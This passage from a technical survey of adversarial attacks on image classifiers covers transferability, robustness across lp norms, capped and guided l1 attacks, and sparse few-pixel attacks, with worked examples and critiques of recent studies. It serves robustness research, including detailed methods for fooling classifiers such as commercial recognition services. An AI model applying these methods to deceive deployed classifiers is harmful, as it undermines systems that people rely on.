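The last column uses the standard budgets, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The largest difference was under ℓ2, on an ImageNet classifier whose robust accuracy was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the ensemble. Under ℓ∞, the norm researchers have worked on most, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average.

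The optimality scores favour the ensemble because Scionis and colleagues calculated the best known distances from the same pool of attacks used to build it, and that pool did not include AutoAttack. They also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. The robust accuracies avoid this problem because they count errors within the same budget.

An attack can also score close to 100% despite large errors. Suppose the smallest known distance is 0.1 for 99 images and 10 for one robust image. An attack that finds 0.2 for each of the 99 overestimates almost every distance by a factor of two, yet its optimality is 99%, because the robust image makes ε₀ so large that the other errors are small relative to it. Optimality can therefore rank attacks on the same classifier, but it does not show how far off their distances are.

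### Do confident examples transfer better?

An example transfers if it fools a classifier other than the substitute, which is the classifier the attacker used to compute it. Many researchers have expected fixed-budget examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence to transfer better than minimum-norm examples, which stop at the substitute's decision boundary. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues called this view widely acknowledged, citing earlier work. Their attacks all maximised confidence within a budget, so they did not compare the two kinds of example.

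Their theory does explain why a larger budget should help. For an ℓ2 attack of size ε on a linear substitute, the real classifier's score falls by

ε · ‖w‖₂ · cos θ,

where w is the real classifier's weight vector and θ is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. Suppose both have a score of 1.2 and weight vectors of length 3.74, and cos θ is 0.6. The smallest attack on the substitute has size 0.32 and brings its score to zero, but lowers the real score only from 1.2 to 0.48. The attacker would need a perturbation of size 0.53 in the same direction to fool the real classifier.

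In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when the gradients of the substitute and target classifiers pointed in similar directions. More strongly regularised substitutes also worked better on average, but required larger perturbations.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) later compared both kinds of attack on commercial image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender, the study produced 36,000 altered images from 200 photographs and 180 combinations of substitute model and attack. On average the attacks transferred poorly. The fast gradient sign method transferred best, followed by PGD and then Carlini and Wagner's attack.

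This ranking supports the view that fixed-budget examples transfer better, but it does not support confidence as the reason. PGD searches longer than the single-step method for a high loss on the substitute, yet its examples transferred less well. Raising Carlini and Wagner's confidence setting κ often did not improve transfer either, although a larger gap between the predicted probabilities was associated with better transfer.

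Perturbation size may explain part of the ranking. Mao and colleagues found that transfer was much more strongly related to a perturbation's ℓ2 size than to its ℓ∞ size. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every colour value by the full ε, which gives almost the largest ℓ2 size that an ℓ∞ budget allows. PGD can change some values by less, and Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to keep the total change small.

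Targeting also complicates the comparison. Carlini and Wagner's attack was targeted in these tests, while the sign method and PGD were untargeted, and targeted attacks generally transferred less well. A cleaner test would scale up each minimum-norm perturbation to the size of its fixed-budget counterpart before comparing them.

### Does robustness carry over between norms?

Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in the others, but often very little. A CIFAR-10 classifier that is robust on an image at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is also robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. In the other direction, robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, which is about 0.03, or about one-sixteenth of the standard ℓ2 budget.

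For some data, no classifier can be robust in two norms at once. Suppose the first feature is 1 in every malicious file and 0 in every legitimate one, and 100 other features are all 0.55 in malicious files and 0.45 in legitimate ones. A classifier that uses only the first feature withstands any ℓ∞ attack smaller than 0.5. A classifier that averages the other 100 features withstands any ℓ1 attack smaller than 5.

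One possible input has a first feature of 1 and other features of 0.45. An attacker can reach it from a malicious file with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or from a legitimate file with an ℓ1 budget of 1. Whichever label a classifier gives this input, one of the two attacks succeeds. The example is artificial, so only experiments can show how strong the conflict is for real images.

The tests in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* suggest that it can be substantial. The table gives the smallest median distance that any attack found for each of four digit classifiers.

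| Training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 | 5.57 | 1.41 | 0.134 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 8 | 2.95 | 1.23 | 0.330 |
| For provable ℓ∞ robustness | 5 | 1.96 | 0.79 | 0.402 |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 15 | 12.04 | 2.50 | 0.226 |

Both classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness were easier to fool under ℓ1 and ℓ2 than the undefended one. The classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks was more robust than the undefended one in every norm. The networks also differ in design, so training may not explain all of these results.

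Scionis and colleagues report more recent results on CIFAR-10. Their AutoAttack and ensemble runs each give an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the table shows the lower of the two. The budgets are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (highest area under the ℓ∞ curve) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
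| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The two ResNet-18 classifiers are the fairest to compare because they come from the same research group and have the same design. Training against ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ attacks lowered ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 13 points but raised ℓ1 robust accuracy by 39 points. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move 12 colour values across their whole range, while the ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each value to 8/255.

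The classifier trained against three norms together was fairly robust in all of them but not the most robust in any. It can classify at most 35.5% of the images correctly under all three attacks, because its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is no higher than that. For the ResNet-18 classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks, the limit is 43.1%. The two classifiers differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that training against several norms is a mistake.

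The ImageNet results show that testing classifiers only under the norm they were trained against can miss large differences in their robustness under other norms. All ten classifiers had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Two of them had almost the same robust accuracy under ℓ∞ (45.2% and 46.0%) but very different robust accuracy under ℓ1 (8.1% and 36.0%) and ℓ2 (4.8% and 25.6%).

### What attack runs cannot establish

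All these distances and robust accuracies are upper bounds, and stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered them. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a claimed robust accuracy of 62.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which the best evaluation had reduced to 59.5% by 2021. Another classifier's claimed robust accuracy of 67.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 fell to 65.5% under FMN, on a sample of 1,000 images.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new classifier with an established one. If the new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established one's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new classifier, because more queries can only lower its curve. A full 12,000-query comparison would give the same result. Neither comparison settles which classifier is more robust, because a stronger attack might lower the established classifier's curve further.

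Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence when they all search in the same way. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* cites a defence against which several projected-gradient attacks failed for similar reasons. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient attacks in their ensembles, and they warn that these cannot reliably test a defence that hides its gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, but its settings are the same for every defence. Researchers therefore also recommend adaptive attacks, which a tester designs around the particular defence and which can expose weaknesses that the standard attacks miss.

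## Experiments on where a perturbation budget is spent

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image, but the attacker can concentrate that change in a few features or spread it over thousands. A success rate at a fixed budget does not distinguish between these cases. Researchers study how much the placement matters by holding the total fixed and limiting, steering or measuring where the attack places the change.

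### A total budget with a per-feature cap

The simplest way to limit concentration is to add a per-feature cap c to the total budget B. A perturbation is then feasible if

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, and |δᵢ| ≤ c and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i.

A cap of c = 1 has no effect, because the valid range already stops any feature from changing by more than 1. If c is small enough that all d features can change by c without exceeding B, the total budget has no effect and only the ℓ∞ limit remains.

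Effective support measures how widely a perturbation spreads:

‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂².

If k features change by equal amounts, the effective support is k. Very small changes add little to it. A perturbation that moves one feature by 1 and 99 others by 0.001 has an ℓ0 size of 100 but an effective support of 1.2.

For the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, −2, 1, 0) and a score of 1.2, a tighter cap makes the smallest ℓ1 attack larger and more spread out.

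| Cap | Smallest ℓ1 attack | ℓ1 size | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.225, 0, 0) | 0.475 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0) | 0.6 | 3 |

With a cap below 0.2, the minimum ℓ∞ distance, no total budget is large enough.

Suppose the attacker has a total budget B and can change each feature by at most c. If B is a multiple of c and the features' valid ranges don't limit the changes, the best attack on a linear classifier moves the B/c features with the largest absolute weights by c each. This lowers the score by B times the average of those absolute weights. Without the cap, the score would fall by B times the largest absolute weight. The cap therefore weakens the attack only slightly when many features have absolute weights close to the largest.

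To use the cap in a gradient attack, the attacker has to project each proposed perturbation v onto the joint feasible set. The nearest feasible perturbation is

zᵢ = clip( sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), lower limit, upper limit ),

where the limits for feature i are max(−c, −xᵢ) and min(c, 1 − xᵢ). The formula applies the ordinary ℓ1 reduction, with λ as the common amount, and then clips the result. If clipping alone meets the total budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, the attacker finds the λ that makes the total exactly B by repeatedly halving an interval.

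Suppose the ℓ1 budget is B = 0.5, the limit on each coordinate is c = 0.25, and the proposed perturbation is (−0.5, 0.3, −0.1, 0). The joint projection uses λ = 0.075 and gives (−0.25, 0.225, −0.025, 0), which lowers the example's score to −0.025, so the classifier mislabels it. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball first and then clipping gives (−0.25, 0.15, 0, 0), which uses only 0.4 of the 0.5 budget and leaves the score at 0.15, so the attack fails.

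### How much success survives a cap

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added the cap to the ℓ1 versions of APGD and FMN and to SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack that at each step changes only the features with the steepest gradients. They ran all three attacks on six ordinarily trained image classifiers, for 18 settings in total. The total budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 20 for ImageNet. In each setting they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

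A cap of 32/255 or less met this criterion in all 18 settings, and the median selected cap was 8/255. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, the median peak change fell by 80%, and the median effective support nearly tripled. The table shows five of the settings. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Classifier | Attack | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
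|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | FMN | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

Some of these figures follow from the design. The selection rule guarantees that every setting keeps at least 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97%. The cap also forces the changes to spread, because effective support is always at least ‖δ‖₁/c. An attack that uses a budget of 4 under a cap of 16/255 therefore has an effective support of at least about 64.

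The last row shows a more serious problem. A cap only removes perturbations from the search, so a perfect attack could not do better with one. Yet APGD's success rate against ViT-B/16 rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search missed many errors within its budget. Measured against 78.8%, the selected cap of 4/255 kept only 85% of the success and would fail the 95% criterion.

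Shirian and colleagues examined a smaller gap of this kind on ResNet-50. With one run, APGD's success rate was 4 percentage points higher under a cap of 64/255 than without one. With the best of five runs, the gap shrank to 2 points. A weak uncapped search can therefore make a cap look less restrictive than it is. This matters less on CIFAR-10, because uncapped APGD and FMN came within 3 points of the full AutoAttack ensemble.

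A large budget can also hide how much extra perturbation a cap requires. In the linear example, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 succeeds with or without a cap of 0.25, while an attacker with a budget of 0.45 succeeds only without it. The experiments fit this explanation. When Shirian and colleagues compared each budget with one half its size, the larger budget allowed a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 settings and the same cap in the other eight. Measuring how the smallest successful ℓ1 perturbation grows as the cap tightens would show the effect more directly.

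### Capping during the search or afterwards

On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255 on each change, the ℓ1 attacks APGD and FMN both succeeded on about 92% of the images when they enforced the cap throughout the search. Running the ordinary attacks and then clipping their largest changes, which might save a tester effort, reduced success to 46.7% for APGD and 3.8% for FMN.

Clipping removes part of the perturbation without using the freed budget on other features. In the linear example, clipping (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) to a maximum change of 0.25 leaves a score of 0.45, although a change of 0.225 to the second feature would complete the attack. FMN probably loses more from clipping than APGD because it looks for perturbations that barely cross the decision boundary, so even a small reduction can restore the correct label. The 88-point gap is therefore a reason to be cautious about clipping, but it does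 not measure how much the attacks depend on concentrated changes.

Capped attacks could also look less concentrated because they use less of the total budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same ℓ1 size for each successful capped perturbation. The median values for APGD were as follows.

| | Peak change, capped | Peak change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
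|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |

The uncapped attack succeeded on 99% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97% of the ImageNet ones. So for most images on which the capped attack succeeds, two perturbations of the same ℓ1 size both work, even though they are distributed very differently. The comparison leaves out the images on which the capped attack failed, and those are the ones that may require a concentrated perturbation.

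### Adversarially trained classifiers

The results varied more for classifiers trained to resist attacks. APGD needed a cap of at least 32/255 to keep 95% of its success against a classifier trained on ℓ1 attacks, and at least 64/255 against one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. No tested cap kept 95% of its success against either of two classifiers trained on ℓ∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet.

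This last result makes sense because ℓ∞ training prepares a classifier for small changes to every feature at once. If the cap is no larger than the training budget, the attacker can only use perturbations that the classifier was trained to resist.

SLIDE seems to contradict this on the ImageNet classifier, where its success rate did not fall under a cap of 4/255. But even without the cap, SLIDE fooled the classifier on only 6% of the images (about 44 of 731), while APGD fooled it on 21%. SLIDE evidently missed many of the errors that larger changes could cause, so its result is weak evidence about whether the cap matters for a stronger attack.

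### Steering the budget towards sensitive pixels

In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) studied attacks that start with the opposite problem, because they spread their changes almost evenly over the image. The researchers attacked ten adversarially trained classifiers, allowing an average change of 4/255 per colour value, with caps that varied randomly from pixel to pixel around 12/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, this average gives a total ℓ1 budget of about 48, twelve times the budget in the study of capped attacks. Using all of it requires changing at least about a third of the values.

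Their method first computes how sensitive the true class's score is to each pixel of the original image. It takes the average absolute gradient over the pixel's three colours, limits extreme values, and rescales the results so that their mean is 1. This gives each value i an importance Mᵢ. The attack then maximises its usual loss plus a weight times

(1/B) · Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|.

Changing a pixel of above-average importance raises this sum, and changing one of below-average importance lowers it. The feasible set stays the same, so any difference in success comes from the search.

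Shirian and Vadaei compared this guided attack with three others under the same constraints: APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on the difference-of-logits ratio, and an attack on the margin between class probabilities. The other three put 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change into the most important tenth of pixels. The guided attack put 19.2% to 30.4% there, and its success rate was 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points higher than the best of the three. The largest gain was on an ImageNet classifier, where the success rate rose from 37.2% to 54.9%.

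The caps limit how much of the budget can go to the most important pixels. With a cap of 12/255 per pixel, a tenth of the pixels can use only about 30% of the budget. On some CIFAR-10 classifiers, the guided attack therefore changed the most important pixels by almost the maximum allowed.

To see what caused the gain, Shirian and Vadaei changed the importance map and reran the attack on one classifier per dataset.

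| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Without subtracting the mean (Mᵢ instead of Mᵢ − 1) | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Gradient map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

If the mean is not subtracted, the added term rewards larger changes everywhere, and the attack does worse than with no guidance. A random map, which contains no information about the classifier, still produced between 31% and 43% of the full gain. On CIFAR-10, even a map that favoured the least important pixels did as well as a random one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making the changes uneven, whatever the pattern.

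The likely reason is that the attack, like the fast gradient sign method, changes every value by the same amount at each step. This suits an ℓ∞ limit, but under an ℓ1 limit, changes to insensitive features use up budget that sensitive ones could have used. Uneven guidance partly corrects this.

A comparison with an attack designed for ℓ1 supports this explanation. Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge that ℓ1-APGD, adapted to the same caps, remained stronger than their method on all three classifiers they tested it on. ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 32.6% of images on CIFAR-10, 49.2% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% on ImageNet, while their method succeeded on 18.0%, 32.5% and 36.0%. The gains of up to 17.70 points show how much a poorly suited search can improve, but they don't show that the improved search is better than an attack designed for ℓ1.

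Concentrating the perturbation more did not always help. On CIFAR-10, raising the guidance weight from 0 to 0.35 increased the success rate from 10.2% to 20.6%. Raising it to 1 put an even larger share of the change in the most important tenth, but the success rate fell to 14.7%.

The attack clips each change to its cap and then projects onto the ℓ1 ball. This order uses the full budget but does not always give the nearest feasible perturbation. Replacing these two steps with the exact joint projection changed the success rate by at most 0.4 points.

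Spreading the changes weakened the attack only slightly in the study of capped attacks, while concentrating them helped in *Don't Waste the Noise*. The two results are compatible because the attacks started at opposite extremes of concentration. Even with the cap, the APGD attack on CIFAR-10 had an effective support of only 90 of 3,072 values, about 3%. The unguided attacks in *Don't Waste the Noise* had an effective support of more than 80% of the pixels on the same dataset, and guidance reduced it to about 40%. Apparently, an attack weakens little when its changes are spread over many sensitive features, but a great deal when they also cover insensitive ones.

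Both studies are preprints from 2026, and Shirian and Vadaei are authors of both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

An attacker can also control the spread of the perturbation without a cap, by choosing an ℓp norm with p between 1 and 2. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula predicts that the best perturbation becomes steadily less concentrated as p rises.

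Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on nine network designs and four image datasets. For each p, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original value, so that the attacks were equally effective. They then measured how sparse the perturbations were, meaning how much of the change fell on a few values, and how smoothly the change varied between neighbouring pixels. One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, is

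(√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1).

The ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the effective support, so this measure falls as effective support rises. The measure is 1 when a single value changes and 0 when all values change equally.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at around 1.4. Sparsity generally fell, but it had a peak near p = 1.3 instead of declining steadily from p = 1. Duhme and colleagues concluded that p between 1.3 and 1.5 gives the best combination of the two.

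The peak is weak evidence against the linear prediction because the attack algorithm changed along with the norm. The experiments used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and, for larger p, a Frank-Wolfe attack, which maximises a linear approximation of the loss over the feasible set at each step. Duhme and colleagues name this switch as the main reason for the peak. The paper is also inconsistent about how the switch affects sparsity. One sentence describes ℓ1-APGD's perturbations as sparser than those of the Frank-Wolfe attack at p = 1.01, while others describe them as less sparse.

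The smoothness result has a different weakness, which is that Duhme and colleagues' smoothness measures depend on the size of the perturbation as well as its shape. Halving every change would make a perturbation count as smoother. Equally effective attacks usually need a smaller ℓ2 size as p approaches 2, which could account for part of the rise in measured smoothness. The recommended range of p also depends on how they rescaled the measures to compare them, and a user who cares more about sparsity than smoothness would choose a different p.

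### Which changes contribute to the attack

In the earlier paper *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to measure directly how much different parts of an image contribute to an attack. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid and repeated the attack with only some of the regions open to change. A region's attribution is its Shapley value, which is how much the perturbation shrinks when that region becomes available, averaged over many choices of the other available regions.

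Perturbations from ℓ∞ attacks covered whole images fairly evenly, but their attributions concentrated in a few regions, such as the face in a portrait. The attributions for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were also more alike than the perturbations themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between the two attacks averaged 0.68 to 0.76 for attributions and 0.47 to 0.67 for perturbation sizes. Each average comes from only ten samples.

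Some regions had negative attributions, which would imply that the attacker needed a larger perturbation when allowed to change them. A perfect attack could leave such a region unchanged, so these values reflect failures of the search.

Wang and colleagues also measured interactions between changed pixels by comparing the Shapley value of a group of pixels, treated as a single unit, with the sum of the pixels' separate values. The two are always equal for a linear classifier, but they can differ for a network because the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the others.

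Wang and colleagues read a positive difference as cooperation and a negative one as conflict, but this can be misleading. Suppose three changed pixels fool a network only when all three are present. Each has a value of one third. If two of them are treated as a unit, the unit and the third pixel each have a value of one half. The difference for the pair is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, which counts as conflict even though the attack fails if either pixel is missing.

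*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) found that perturbations with larger interactions tended to transfer less well to other classifiers, and that penalising interactions during the attack improved transfer.

None of these experiments shows how much of a budget goes to features that have no effect. Peak change, effective support and the share in the most important tenth describe the perturbation, not the classifier's response to it. Changes outside the most important tenth may still contribute to the attack, because the importance map comes from gradients at the original image, and a feature with no gradient there can begin to matter once other features change. A pixel with a Shapley value of zero can also affect the attack, because it may help in some combinations and hinder in others.

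A more direct test would be to restore changed features to their original values, one at a time and in groups, and recompute the class scores.

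## Attacks that may change only a few features

An ℓ0 budget limits the number of features an attacker can change, whereas an ℓ1 budget limits the total change to the input. Under an ℓ0 budget, each changed feature can take any value in its valid range. Researchers call these attacks sparse, or few-pixel attacks when the inputs are images. The attacker has to choose which features to change as well as how far to move them, and gradient methods are poorly suited to choosing the features.

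### Counting pixels or colour values

In the minimum-norm form, the ℓ0 problem is

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i,

where ‖δ‖₀ is the number of changed features. In the fixed-budget form, it is

minimise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i,

where the budget k is a whole number.

For colour images, some studies count changed pixels and others count changed colour values. Turning one black pixel white changes one pixel but three colour values. Changing k values affects at most k pixels, and changing k pixels affects at most 3k values. True robust accuracy under a limit of 20 pixels therefore lies between true robust accuracy under a limit of 60 values and under a limit of 20 values.

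### Why the problem is hard

For a two-class linear classifier, an attacker can solve the problem exactly by sorting the features by how much each can lower the score, then changing as many from the top as the limit allows. Feature i can lower the score by at most its absolute weight times the distance it can still move in the direction that lowers the score. In the earlier example, with weights (3, −2, 1, 0) and input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), these amounts are 1.5, 1.4, 0.4 and 0. The best attack on two features lowers the first to 0 and raises the second to 1, which reduces the score by 2.9.

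This shortcut fails for targeted attacks, even on a linear classifier. Suppose every feature starts at 0, the target class always scores 0, and every other class scores 1 minus the sum of the features on its own list. To bring all the other classes down to the target's score, the attacker must change at least one feature on each list. Finding the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each list is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard.

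In a neural network, the effect of one feature can also depend on the others. If two features a and b start at 0 and the margin is 0.5 − max(0, a + b − 1), raising only one of them to 1 leaves the margin at 0.5, but raising both lowers it to −0.5. An attacker who tests one feature at a time would miss this pair. Testing every subset is rarely possible, because a 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20.

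Gradient methods work poorly here because the feasible set is not convex, as with the earlier cross made of two axes. Projection keeps only the k largest changes, so the search can get stuck on the same features. Suppose the budget is two pixels, the current changes are 0.9 and 0.8, and a gradient step changes a third pixel by 0.1. Projection discards the third change, even if changing that pixel fully would work best.

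Predicting the effect of a full change is unreliable too. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves that if a pixel changes by v, the true change in the margin, Δm, satisfies

|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2,

where g is the margin's gradient at that pixel, C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient changes as the pixel changes. Suppose that raising a grey pixel from 0 to v changes the margin by −v + 2v². The slope at 0 is −1, so the linear approximation predicts that a full change lowers the margin by 1. It actually raises the margin by 1. Here λ is 4, so the error of 2 is as large as the bound allows.

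An ℓ∞ attack avoids much of this error by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient. For a single greyscale pixel, the predicted effect of a step of 8/255 is about 32 times smaller than that of a change from black to white, but the bound on the error is about 1,000 times smaller.

### Replacing the count with something easier

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an early method, works directly with the number of changed features and searches greedily. It uses gradients to score how much changing each feature would help the attack, then changes the most promising ones. It searches over pairs of features, and there are about 307,000 pairs in a 28-by-28 digit and about 11 billion in a 224-by-224 colour image. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) therefore did not run it on ImageNet in *SparseFool*.

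Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack starts from a solution to their ℓ2 attack, which may change every feature. It then repeatedly excludes features that contribute little and reruns the ℓ2 attack on the rest, until that attack fails. This procedure is greedy, so excluding the wrong feature early can lead to a larger final set of changed features.

SparseFool replaces the count of changed features with the ℓ1 norm, which favours changes to few features. It first runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary around that point as flat. It then changes one feature at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight, until the input reaches the flat boundary or the feature reaches the end of its range. If the network still gives the original label, SparseFool repeats the process from the new point.

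Limits on the range of pixel values matter much more in these attacks than in attacks that change every pixel slightly. Modas and colleagues tried an ℓ1 version of DeepFool without these limits, and it fooled an ImageNet classifier on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. After they clipped the results to valid pixel values, only 13% of the attacks still worked. SparseFool applies the limits throughout. On handwritten digits, its perturbations were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's, and it ran 4.7 times faster.

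Minimizing the ℓ1 norm can still select the wrong subset of features. Suppose the first feature in the linear example starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and b changes so that the score stays at 1.2. The smallest ℓ1 attack lowers the first feature to 0 and raises the second by 0.45, for a total change of 0.55. Raising the second feature alone by 0.6 also works, and although the total change is slightly larger, it alters only one feature.

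Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function that approximates it more closely:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

The attack counts a change of 0.3 as 0.99 of a feature and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It minimises the average of these counts over all features, plus a loss that is zero if the classifier makes an error and at least 1 otherwise. Because the average is always below 1, any perturbation that causes an error has a lower objective than any that does not, so the attacker does not need to tune the weight c that Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack requires.

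The smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes in place, so σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. It raises the threshold when the classifier mislabels the current input and lowers it otherwise. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the full method changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values, compared with more than 3,000 without this thresholding and 52 for FMN.

In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) write the perturbation as a mask multiplied by a set of changes. The mask has one entry between 0 and 1 for each colour value, and its entries add up to at most k. No change may exceed ε. The limit on the mask is another ℓ1 substitute for limiting the number of changed values, since 2k entries of 0.5 would also satisfy it. The attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which at each step moves the mask towards the k entries that look most useful.

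Group-sparse attacks count groups of features instead of single features. In the simplest case, each group is the three colour values of one pixel. StrAttack limits the number of changed groups as well as the size of the changes, but Imtiaz and colleagues describe its perturbations as slow to compute, noticeable and not very sparse. A patch attack requires the changed pixels to lie together, which makes it much easier to choose which pixels to change. A five-by-five patch has only 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

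### Sparse PGD, random search and sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse PGD (sPGD) is a fixed-budget attack that replaces the choice of pixels with a continuous score for each pixel. It takes gradient steps on these scores and the pixel values, and redraws the scores when progress stalls. It accepts each new perturbation even if the margin has risen.

Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It starts with k changed pixels, then repeatedly restores some of them and changes others chosen at random. It randomly sets each colour value of a newly changed pixel to 0 or 1. Sparse-RS keeps a swap only if the loss improves, and it swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

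*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a calculation to show why keeping only improvements matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, each lowers the margin by the same amount, and an attacker who can change up to 20 pixels needs ten of the helpful ones. Drawing a new set each time, without information about which pixels help, succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping only improvements takes about 300 steps on average.

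Sparse-AutoAttack, the current standard for testing robustness to few-pixel attacks, combines Sparse-RS with two versions of sPGD and counts an image as robust only if all three attacks fail. The usual measure of compute counts a forward pass through the network as one unit and a backward pass as two. Each step of sPGD therefore takes 3 units and each step of Sparse-RS takes 1, so the ensemble takes up to 7 units per step. It often takes fewer, because later attacks run only on images where the earlier ones failed.

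### Gradient-guided random search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), which uses gradients to suggest swaps but not to decide whether to keep them:

1. Change k random pixels to random values, and compute the margin and its gradient.
2. Give every unchanged pixel an add score, which is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts from changing it.
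3. Give every changed pixel a drop score, which is the fall in the margin that the gradient attributes to its current change.
4. Draw some unchanged pixels at random, favouring high add scores, and the same number of changed pixels, favouring low drop scores.
5. Restore the chosen changed pixels, and set each colour value of the new ones to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient favours.
6. Keep the swap only if the true margin falls, then return to step 2.

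If pixel i has colour values x_ic and the margin's gradient there is g_ic, its add score is

Φᵢ = Σ_c max(−g_ic(1 − x_ic), g_ic x_ic).

For a pixel with colour values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and gradient (−1, 0.5, 0), the best change raises red to 1 and lowers green to 0. The add score is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.25. A changed pixel j with current change v_jc has the drop score κⱼ = −Σ_c g_jc v_jc. When the margin is 0.5 or more, GRS uses the gradient of the cross-entropy instead, but still bases its decisions on the margin.

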